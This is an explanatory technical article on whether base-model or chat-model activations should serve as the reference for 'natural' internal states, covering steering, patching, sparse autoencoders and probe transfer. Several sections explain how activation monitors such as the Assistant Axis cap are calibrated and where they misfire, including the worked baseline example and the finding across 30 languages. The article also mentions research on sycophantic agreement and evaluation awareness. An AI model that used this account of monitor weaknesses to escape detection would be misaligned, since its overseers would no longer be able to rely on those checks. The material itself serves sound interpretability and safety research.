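# Base-model and chat-model activations as rival standards for what counts as a natural internal state

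## What does it mean to call an activation natural, and natural for which model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. An activation, or state, is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 8,192 numbers.

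Researchers usually take these vectors from the residual stream, a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. It appeals to anyone who wants to observe or change a model's internal state because one vector per token carries everything that the rest of the network has to work with.

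Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. The result is a base model, which will continue any document it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model that acts as an assistant, through supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, optimisation towards answers that people prefer, or reinforcement learning. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as able to play many characters, and post-training as teaching it to play one in particular. The base and chat models share an architecture, so their activation vectors have the same length and a researcher can subtract one from the other.

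A chat model's text is also formatted with a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. The full deployment format adds whatever else surrounds the conversation in a real product, such as a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), tool calls and the model's written reasoning.

### Why anyone asks

Much research on activations consists of editing them. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with values from a different run. Both can put the model into a state it might never enter by itself. It is then unclear whether the model's response reflects its ordinary workings or only how it handles a foreign vector.

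Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared edited with unedited states for three popular editing techniques. With each technique, the edited states were further from the natural states than natural states were from one another. They also cite patching experiments that multiplied the strength of a feature by up to 15. They worry that an unnatural state can activate parts of the network that are inactive on every ordinary input, but they add that the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

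An instruction in a prompt shifts the activations that follow it, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats this as a kind of steering. It finds that the usual steering methods do not have the same effect on the model. A fixed vector pushes every token equally hard, but learning a separate strength for each token came closer to the effect of a prompt and steered the model better.

A monitor is a program that reads activations while the model runs and looks for unusual ones, so it needs a record of the usual ones. Lu and colleagues built such a record along a single direction, the Assistant Axis. To find it, they recorded the activations of three chat models answering a fixed set of questions, both as themselves and in up to 275 roles such as bard, ghost or consultant. They then subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average default activation. Their safeguard, activation capping,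 sets a floor on this axis and raises any activation that falls below it. The floor reflects a judgement about what is normal, which depends on the conversations they used to calculate it.

### Reachable, typical, and processed as usual

People who call a state natural can mean at least three different things.

Calling an activation natural may mean that it is reachable, meaning that some prompt produces it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use this test in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Because a model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, its prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt can. As a standard for experiments, reachability is strict about tiny differences, since changing a reachable state in the ninth decimal place almost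 surely makes it unreachable, though hardly any experimenter would mind the change. It is also lax about prompts, since the state produced by a page of random characters counts as reachable even if no user ever types anything like it.

Typicality is a matter of degree. A state is typical if it falls where the model's activations usually fall on some collection of texts, and Lu and colleagues' floor is a standard of this kind. This standard excludes the random page and allows the tiny rounding error, which is closer to what most people mean by "natural". However, someone has to choose the collection of texts.

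In the remaining sense, a state is natural if the later layers process it the way they process ordinary states. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested how far this differs from being typical. They collected activations from ordinary documents and fabricated others from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and covariance, so that the spread of each coordinate and the correlations between coordinates matched. They then passed both kinds through the network and measured how much each layer lengthened or shortened the vector. Real activations generally grew a little, while the fabricated ones shrank at many layers.

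At the best layer, this growth rate alone distinguished real states from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. (AUROC is the chance that the test ranks a random real state above a random fabricated one; guessing gives 0.5.) So the model can process a vector unusually even when its mean and covariance look typical. The difference faded as the fabricated vectors passed through further layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

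The opposite mismatch also occurs. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, Finlayson and colleagues steered the activation at a single token into the region where refusal activations lie, and the model refused a harmless request. Mishra and colleagues' argument implies that no prompt would have produced that exact vector, yet the later layers processed it much as they would an activation from a real refusal.

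The study took its natural activations from FineWeb and The Pile, two large collections of web pages and other documents. For some experiments, the researchers deleted all the preceding context except a token that marks the start of the sequence. The chat model's "natural" activations were therefore those it produced on general documents. This is a legitimate choice, but it is far from how people use a chat model.

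### The three parts of a reference

Calling a state typical makes sense only against a reference distribution, and three choices fix such a distribution. One is the weights (base or chat). Another is the text that the model reads. The last is the format of that text together with the token positions at which the researcher collects activations. In symbols, the reference is

P(x | w, t, f)

where x is the activation, w the weights, t the text, and f the format and position. The layer must match as well, because vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) gives their average growth across five sampled layers as a factor of 3.1 in the model GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

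To see what the weights contribute, a researcher has to run both models on the same text. Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B, one of Google's open models. They fed the chat model's answers to the base model and found that the main directions along which the roles differ were nearly identical in the two models. However, they subtracted the average across roles before looking for directions, so the comparison could not have revealed a shift that post-training applied equally to every activation.

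Whether an activation counts as natural can depend on the text, even when the model's weights stay fixed. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used the Assistant Axis and the floor that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English for the chat model Qwen3-32B. The floor is the 25th percentile of the values in the calibration conversations. Yoo and colleagues had the model answer translated questions in 30 other languages, without giving it a role to play, and checked where its average default state fell. English was above the floor and all 30 other languages were below it, and the languages with the least text on the web tended to be furthest below. A safeguard meant to catch the model slipping out of its normal character would therefore adjust the average default state of a Spanish or Swahili conversation in which nothing had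 gone wrong. These are averages per language, so they do not show how many individual tokens the safeguard would change, and no human checked the translations. Still, a few bad translations are unlikely to explain a result that held in all 30 languages.

Format and position matter because some tokens serve unusual functions. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), the activations come from the final token of the chat template, just before the assistant's answer starts. That token carries no content, and a collection of web pages has no position quite like it. The first token of a sequence is even more unusual, since in many models its activation has enormous values in a few fixed coordinates. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to remove this outlier from two small models by giving them a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outlier reappeared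 inside the new channel. Finlayson and colleagues kept the start token in their experiments because, without it, the one remaining token moved into first place and its activation vector could become extremely long, even though the word was the same.

The three parts apply to reachability too. Mishra and colleagues count every token sequence up to the maximum length as a prompt. A deployed assistant wraps the user's text in its template, so a person typing into it can produce fewer of these sequences and reach fewer states.

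### A worked example along one direction

Suppose a researcher picks one direction and measures each activation along it, giving a single number per activation. In this invented example, base activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, chat activations have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and chat activations at template tokens have mean 6 and standard deviation 0.5. An activation's distance from a reference group is how far it lies from that group's mean, divided by that group's standard deviation.

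| Reference | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of a state at 5.5 | Distance of a state at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Chat model | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Chat model at template tokens | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 |

A monitor that flags states more than 4 standard deviations from its baseline mean would give different results for the same activations depending on the baseline. With a baseline from the base model, it would flag the state at 5.5 and pass the state at 0. With a baseline from template tokens, it would flag the state at 0 and pass the state at 5.5. With the general chat baseline, it would pass both.

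The spread matters as much as the mean. The state at 0 is only twice as far from the template mean as from the chat mean, but template tokens vary half as much, so the distance rises from 3 standard deviations to 12. Steering has the same problem within a single conversation. Adding 3 to a chat state at 3 moves it to 6, which is three standard deviations from the mean for an ordinary chat token but average for a template token. Researchers often add their steering vector at every position, and in this example no single strength would suit every position.

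Real activations vary along thousands of correlated directions, and Mahalanobis distance extends the count of standard deviations to this case. Measuring along a single direction can miss much of the variation. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, all the main persona directions together explain between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat data, so a state could score as normal on their monitor and still be very strange in other respects.

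### Sparse autoencoders, and two ways to score them

Much of the evidence about whole activations comes from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

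The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The simplest σ zeroes negative numbers. McDougall and colleagues favour one that zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each entry. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength of firing on each token. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has numbers. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, 8 and 32 times the length of the activation.

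Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of latents that fire. Without the penalty, as Shu and colleagues explain, the network could copy its input without separating anything. With it, the dictionary has to spend its few active latents on patterns that recur in the training activations. An SAE therefore depends on a reference from the start, and a poor reconstruction is one sign that an activation differs from those it learned on. (A crosscoder extends the idea to paired activations from two models.)

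The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation of the data under test. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always answering with the mean scores 1. The score can also exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out. The invented numbers above show how. Take a useless reconstruction that always returns 0, the base mean. On base activations its FVU is 1. On chat activations the average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10 against a variance of 1, so the FVU is 10. At template tokens it is (6² + 0.25) / 0.25 = 145. Both the error and the yardstick change with the reference, and anyone comparing two FVUs should check both.

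FVU weights each direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. Splicing loss instead measures how much next-token loss rises when the reconstructions replace the real activations. Next-token loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rise of 0.089 for Llama 3.1 8B, from a baseline of 2.725, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.91 on (geometric) average.

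In the same study, passing the single direction of greatest variance around the SAE unchanged reduced the added loss from 0.115 to 0.065 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 3% for Llama. Some papers, including *SharedSAE* (2026), rescale the loss so that 1 means unchanged behaviour and 0 means no better than inserting the mean activation.

Published dictionaries for base and chat models often differ in more than one part of the reference. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 base models on activations from pretraining text. For the chat models, they took user prompts from two public datasets, had the models write the answers, and continued training the base SAEs on activations from the resulting conversations. Differences between a base SAE and its chat counterpart can therefore come from the model's weights or from the text. The reported scores also leave out padding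 tokens and the tokens that start and end a sequence, so they don't measure how well the SAEs work at those positions.

### The case for each candidate

One reason to use the base model as the standard is that pretraining text covers far more than conversations with an assistant. A base model also has no trained manner of answering to complicate the analysis, which is why *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* excludes instruction-tuned models from its study of arithmetic. The near-identical role directions in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B also suggest that a chat model inherits much of its internal structure from the base model.

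The argument for using the chat model as the standard is that it is the model people use. A researcher who wants to explain a refusal, or the model's default persona, is studying something that post-training shaped. If base-model activations were the standard, states that the chat model enters in every conversation could look like anomalies.

The argument for using the chat model in its deployment format as the standard is that a monitor in a real product reads only that model's activations in that format. Its inputs include template tokens, system prompts and messages from users who write in Swahili. The floor on the Assistant Axis calibrated on English text used the right weights and template, but it went wrong because the calibration text was too narrow.

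## How much does post-training change a model's activations, and where?

The choice between base and chat references matters only as far as post-training moves the activations. The simplest measure of this movement is the difference between the two models' activations for the same token of the same text, at the same layer:

δ = h_post − h_base

The mean shift is the average difference between the chat model's and base model's activations over many texts. It measures how far, and in what direction, the centre of the distribution has moved. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two models' activation vectors and ignores their lengths.

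Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of activations. Put one model's activations in a matrix X and the other's in a matrix Y, with one row per text, and subtract the average of each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the texts lie in the same arrangement relative to one another in both models, even if one arrangement is a shifted, rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. A chat model could therefore place every activation outside the base model's usual range and still score 1.

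### By layer and by position

By these measures, supervised fine-tuning changes most layers very little. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares OLMo 2 32B, an openly documented model with 64 layers, before and after this stage. CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, and the mean shift stayed below 1.0 in most of those layers. The two versions diverged mainly near the final layer. Part of the late growth in mean shift may occur only because the activation vectors get longer with depth, but a change in length cannot explain a lower CKA. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread, varied across layers in almost the same way in both versions.

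The size of the change also depends on token position. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare activations in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with those in its instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled versions, on a vocabulary of medical procedures. Activations diverged more for questions than for answers, and the distilled version differed most from the base. The paper interprets this as a change in how the model processes questions that leaves its stored knowledge intact. Cosine similarity alone can't establish that, since two vectors can differ in angle and still carry the same information.

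Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the idea with a task with known answers. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. In the main comparison, both versions of a model received the same plain prompt, so only the weights differed.

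In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus (an open Swiss model), CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 at the positions of the text and between 0.44 and 0.99 at the position where the model produces its answer. Google's Gemma 3 changed more, with medians of about 0.8 on the text and 0.2 to 0.3 at the answer. Laubrock warns that CKA comes out too high with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, so the contrast between the positions is better evidence than any single value near 1.

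### Moving a probe from one model to the other

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as human or AI authorship, from a weighted sum of the coordinates of a model's activations. To test whether post-training changed the direction that encodes the property, a researcher trains a probe on the base model's activations and applies it unchanged to the post-trained model's activations on new texts. The transfer deficit is how much worse this probe does than one trained on the post-trained model's activations.

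Laubrock scores both probes and answers with d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1, and a negative value means the judge ranks the texts backwards.

Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the cues were ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models hardly used these cues in their own answers, many of which were near or below chance. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average across the six families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

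At the text positions, the probes transferred between the base and final models with an average deficit of at most 0.15 at any depth. Much of this evidence is weak, because many probes had reached the highest score that the number of texts allowed. The chats are the best test, because a deficit could show up there, and the largest was 0.16. At the last position of the prompt, the deficit grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Probes transferred partly even there, so post-training had reorganised the activations at that position without replacing them entirely.

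Before applying a probe, Laubrock standardised each model's activations with that model's own mean and standard deviation. This isolates the direction that separates the classes, but it also removes any overall shift between the models. That matters for judging naturalness because a monitor calibrated on base activations would not make the same correction.

### Finding the weights and positions responsible

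Changes in late-layer activations can come from the weights of earlier layers, because later layers can amplify a small early change. Researchers use model stitching to test which layers' weights are responsible. They run a prompt through the first layers of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model), pass the residual stream unchanged into the remaining layers of another, and score the hybrid's answers.

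On the textbook summaries, replacing only a base model's early layers with fine-tuned ones was enough to lower its score. Apertus scored 0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, it scored −0.50, compared with 0.59 when the sources were swapped. In OLMo 2, using the fine-tuned model's first 6 layers was enough to produce the whole decline.

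Some of these scores lie outside the range of the two original models, so a hybrid can have effects of its own. On the chats, early base layers removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but 8 early fine-tuned layers did not reproduce it. Every hybrid predicted ordinary text fluently. Base and fine-tuned states in these two models were therefore close enough for each model's upper layers to use the other model's states, which is the sense of "natural" that concerns later processing.

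*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found changes early in the network. It studied how attention heads, which move information between token positions, contribute to a model's tendency to agree with a wrong claim. The mechanism already existed in the base model, but the ten strongest early heads of the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before tuning. The prompts had the same wording for both models, but the tuned model kept its chat template, which may account for some of the increase.

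Activation patching between checkpoints is more selective than stitching. The researcher runs one checkpoint on a prompt and stores its activations, then runs the other on the same prompt, replacing its activations at chosen positions in one layer with the stored ones. If the second checkpoint's answer moves towards the first's, the activations at those positions account for at least part of the difference between the two answers.

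At layer 16 of OLMo 2 and Apertus, swapping the base and fine-tuned models' states on the text changed almost nothing, but swapping their states after the text transferred the full difference on the textbook summaries in both directions. The fine-tuned Apertus model rose from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. Swapping the text states at 12 different layers had no effect at any of them in OLMo 2. In Apertus, it transferred between 22% and 64% of the difference in the lower half of the network, depending on the layer and direction, and nothing from layer 14 on.

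The text states may still matter even if patching them at layer 16 has no effect. By then, the layers below have already carried information from the text to later positions, and the patch doesn't change that information. The result shows where the difference is at layer 16, which may not be where the model computed it. Some positions after the text may also matter more than others, and other researchers have traced much of the effect of chat training to the chat template's tokens.

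### When post-training repairs the answer

Post-training had the opposite effect in a second task, which was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Yet the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's scored −0.88, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the highest possible with this many statements. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged the statements perfectly.

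Stitching located most of this repair in layers 9 to 16, deeper than the layers where authorship judgments changed. Patching showed that the text itself sometimes contributed. Laubrock replaced only the base model's states for the statement, and the table gives the largest share of the repair that this produced.

| Model | Answers of the base model (d′) | Answers after post-training (d′) | Largest share carried by the statement's states |
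|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 82% (layer 12 of 32) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% (layer 12 of 48) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% (layer 14 of 32) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% (layer 11 of 34) |

The figures for OLMo 2 and Apertus come from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and those for Gemma from the final model. The Gemma base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two permitted answers, so their scores are less certain. In all four models, from about the middle of the network onward, the repair came from the positions after the statement.

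When Laubrock put the statement before the question in OLMo 2, the statement's states still carried 75% of the repair at layer 12. A token's activation cannot depend on later tokens, so the large share in this model did not come only from processing the statement in light of the question. Fine-tuning must have changed how the model represents the negated statement itself. Probe scores did not reveal this change because they were perfect both before and after fine-tuning.

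Laubrock also tested how little training is needed to change a model's answers. Fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts raised its d′ to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. With random labels, d′ stayed near zero on both. The correct labels also made the model worse than chance on the chats (−0.58), where different features mark AI writing. Probe results at the text positions changed little. A chat model can therefore answer quite differently from its base model while representing the text in nearly the same way, at least as far as authorship is concerned.

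### Most of the measured change comes in supervised fine-tuning

Developers of a few open models release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, scores on the textbook summaries fell during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the later stages. OLMo 2's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning and ended at −0.44 after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Exceptions included one version of OLMo 3 whose chat judgments declined only during preference optimisation.

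*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar jump in OLMo 2 7B. A probe's accuracy at decoding information from earlier in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. The model's failures to recall that information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, then to 49 and 48 at later stages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the direction of a single probe across Olmo checkpoints. The directions after supervised fine-tuning had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other (angles under 4 degrees). The base model's direction had a cosine with them of 0.72 in the 7B model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34 degrees).

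Supervised fine-tuning came first in all these cases, so its larger effect could be due as much to the order of the stages as to the method. Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour without much effect on a probe's accuracy. In a version of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while probe accuracy showed no trend. The later stages do change some measures. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues that found stronger activations after online reinforcement learning, and weaker or inconsistent changes after preference optimisation.

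Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, followed a version of OLMo 3 through three stages on addition problems. Probes for the carried digit were about equally accurate after supervised fine-tuning and after the final reinforcement learning, but the experiments did not show that the model used the information the probes found. Changing the carry inside the model rarely produced the answer that the changed carry implied. A learned swap of part of the activation did so in 1.6% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning, and replacing whole activations never did.

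The written reasoning did change. All three checkpoints answered more accurately when Dalton gave them reasoning written by the final one. This matters for the choice of reference because a chat model in use reads its own earlier output. Post-training can change its activations by changing that text, even where the base and chat models process any given text the same way.

### The same content in different coordinates

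Post-training can also preserve all of a model's information but change how the model stores it. Suppose it rotates every activation at some layer and adjusts the next layer to undo the rotation. The activations have changed, but the model behaves exactly as before, and any probe retrained on the new activations works as well as the old one.

In an invented example with two coordinates, base activations have mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The state (10, 0) lies one standard deviation from the mean. Rotating it by 30 degrees gives (8.7, 5), which lies √(0.87² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 standard deviations away. The distance grows because the rotation moves the state into a direction where base activations hardly vary. A monitor that uses base activations as its reference would flag the rotated state as highly unusual, even though a probe that reads the first coordinate would still get 87% of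 the original value.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, prove a general version of this point. Let x be the activation, g the rest of the network and G any invertible matrix. Replacing x by Gx and g by g ∘ G⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, since

(g ∘ G⁻¹)(Gx) = g(x)

The argument also covers affine maps, which combine a matrix and a shift, because a constant can be added and subtracted in the same way. The spread of the activations can change greatly while the information in them, and how the network uses it, stays the same. In one of their trained networks, scaling down one group of directions tenfold and compensating at the readout changed that group's share of the variance 20- to 100-fold, with no measurable effect on probes or behaviour.

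Depending on the probe, information that has only shrunk can seem to be gone. In one test, Li and colleagues reduced part of a representation to 3% of its size. An ordinary least-squares probe still recovered it with an R² of 0.954, where R² is the share of variation that the probe predicts. A probe with a penalty on large weights dropped to 0.139, because reading a small signal takes large weights.

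One experiment gave three pairs of released Qwen models, each a base model and its post-trained version, long streams of tokens from random processes with hidden states. The best prediction of such a stream depends on a belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Probes recovered the belief state about equally well from both models in each pair, with peak R² differing by at most 0.05. But the effective rank of the activations in the later half of the network was 12% to 19% lower after post-training, meaning that the activations were spread over fewer directions.

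Li and colleagues also trained small transformers, in which they could check whether the decisions still used the information. They used supervised fine-tuning with labels that gave the model no reason to use part of the belief state. A probe then recovered the component relevant to the next token 98% as well as before, but the effect of the unneeded information on the decision had dropped to 15%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions kept most of that effect but rotated the relevant directions by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe trained on the base model then failed, although a new probe recovered the information intact.

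It is less clear whether released chat models rotate this much. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, hybrids of the base and chat models wrote fluently even though the researcher passed states between them without correction, which suggests that each pair largely shares its coordinates. Single directions can still turn considerably, as the angles of 34 and 44 degrees for evaluation awareness show.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found a possible trace of rotation in the weights. They split each weight matrix into three factors, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the input, those of U are directions in the output, and the numbers in Σ, the singular values, give the strength of the link between each pair. Post-training approximately multiplied the singular values by a common factor α and turned both sets of directions by the same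 rotation Q:

W_post ≈ (U_base Q)(α Σ_base)(V_base Q)ᵀ

In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing the singular values with rescaled ones from the base model barely changed accuracy on school mathematics (85.1% before, 85.6% after) but lowered it from 30.4% to 26.0% on difficult science questions. Undoing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to 0%, and applying the matching rotation to that side restored it to 84.5% on school mathematics.

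The pattern is weaker evidence that post-training reorganises the model than it may seem. When several singular values are nearly equal, the matching columns of U and V can rotate together while W hardly changes, so a small weight update could produce the pattern. Each matrix also has its own Q, so a rotation of this kind in every matrix does not imply a single rotation of the residual stream.

One way to separate a change of coordinates from a change of content is to fit a map between the two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit an affine map

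h_B ≈ h_A P + b

by minimising the squared error on paired activations, together with a second map in the other direction and a penalty if the two fail to cancel out. Their pairs are models of different sizes. Passing activations from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium through the map raised the larger model's next-token loss by 11%, and for two Gemma 2 models the rise was 39%. In another pair, probes trained on the smaller model worked almost as well on the mapped activations of the larger one as the larger model's own probes did.

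The error left after fitting an affine map from base to chat activations would indicate how much of the chat activation such a map cannot recover, but not how far the map had to move the base activations. Fitting the map is appropriate for testing whether two models represent the same things. To judge whether a base activation patched into a chat model is natural there, the relevant measure is the distance between the base and chat activations before any mapping, because the chat model's later layers receive the base activation unchanged.

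### A shift that appears on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning, on a single subject or behaviour, gives the clearest example of a constant shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studied 33 such models, including ones trained on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. The study ran each model, and the model it was fine-tuned from, on 10,000 samples of general text, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. Averaging mostly cancels out effects specific to one text, so the result shows what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

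The average difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models revealed the subject of the training. Converting this difference into words gave results that included "Culinary" for a model trained on baking. Adding it to the activations while the model answered unrelated prompts produced text resembling the fine-tuning data, such as a baking manual instead of a joke. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better.

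Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting on data that share one theme. Removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing general pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. They therefore warn against treating narrow fine-tuning as a stand-in for chat training, which covers many subjects. Their results show that a change in weights alone can shift activations on text unrelated to the training, but they don't show that a chat model has a similar shift.

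### What each measure can miss

The comparisons differ in which changes they can detect, and the gaps follow from how each measure works.

| Measure | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | Changes in spread or correlation that leave the average in place |
| Cosine similarity | Longer or shorter vectors |
| Linear CKA | A constant shift, a rotation or a uniform change of scale |
| Unpenalised probe retrained on each model | Any invertible affine map |
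| Transferred probe, with each model standardised separately | A shift or rescaling of the coordinates, and most changes outside the probe's direction |
| Stitching or patching | Changes that do not affect the chosen answer |

High CKA and successful probe transfer are good evidence that post-training preserves much of the base model's structure on ordinary text. They are weak evidence about whether chat activations are typical of the base model, because typicality depends on the mean and scale, which these measures remove. A probe also measures only one property, so, like the Assistant Axis, it can miss a state that is unusual in other directions. An average over texts can also hide the share of individual tokens at which paired activations diverge.

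## Can a dictionary trained on one model reconstruct the other model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can detect the shifts and rescalings that linear CKA and separately standardised probes miss. If an SAE trained on one model's activations also reconstructs a second model's activations without correction, the second model's activations must lie mostly in the region and along the directions that the SAE learned from the first.

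The question also matters in practice because training SAEs takes a lot of computation. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, and they trained nearly all of the dictionaries on base models. If those dictionaries transfer, researchers don't need to train a second set for the chat model.

### The test and its first results

To run a transfer test, a researcher trains one SAE on model A and another on model B, at the same layer and on the same text, then passes B's activations through both. B's own SAE is the baseline, since even an SAE trained on B leaves much of the variance unexplained. The researcher then compares the two SAEs on explained variance (1 minus the FVU), splicing loss and L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. L0 matters because an SAE can usually reconstruct a vector more closely by using more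 latents.

Four researchers first published this test in 2024. Their main pair was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its chat version. They trained an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the middle of each model's residual stream, using 800 million tokens from The Pile. They then scored both SAEs on both models, again with text from The Pile and without the chat template, so that only the weights differed.

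| Dictionary trained on | Activations from | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Chat | 60.9% | 126 | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 69.2% | 101 | 0.08 |
| Chat | Base | 52.6% | 72 | 0.28 |
| Base | Base | 68.1% | 95 | 0.12 |

Measured by loss, the base dictionary works almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary. Its loss is 0.02 higher, which lowers the probability of the correct token by only about 2%. It does worse on explained variance. The unexplained share rises by over a quarter, from 30.8% to 39.1%, even though the base dictionary used 25 more latents per token. Much of what it misses evidently has little effect on the next token in ordinary text.

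The researchers also expressed the loss as a percentage recovered, where 0% means deleting the activation and 100% means leaving it untouched. The two dictionaries scored 98.85% and 99.01% on the chat model. But deleting the activation raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Even the chat dictionary on the base model, which more than doubled the added loss, scored 96.82%.

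For Mistral, then, transfer works better from base to chat than from chat to base. This could mean that the base model's activations cover most of what the chat model does, while the chat model has lost or moved some of what the base model does. Some of the asymmetry may instead come from latents that failed to reach their firing thresholds. In the L0 column, the chat dictionary fired only 72 latents per token on base activations, against 126 for the base dictionary on chat activations.

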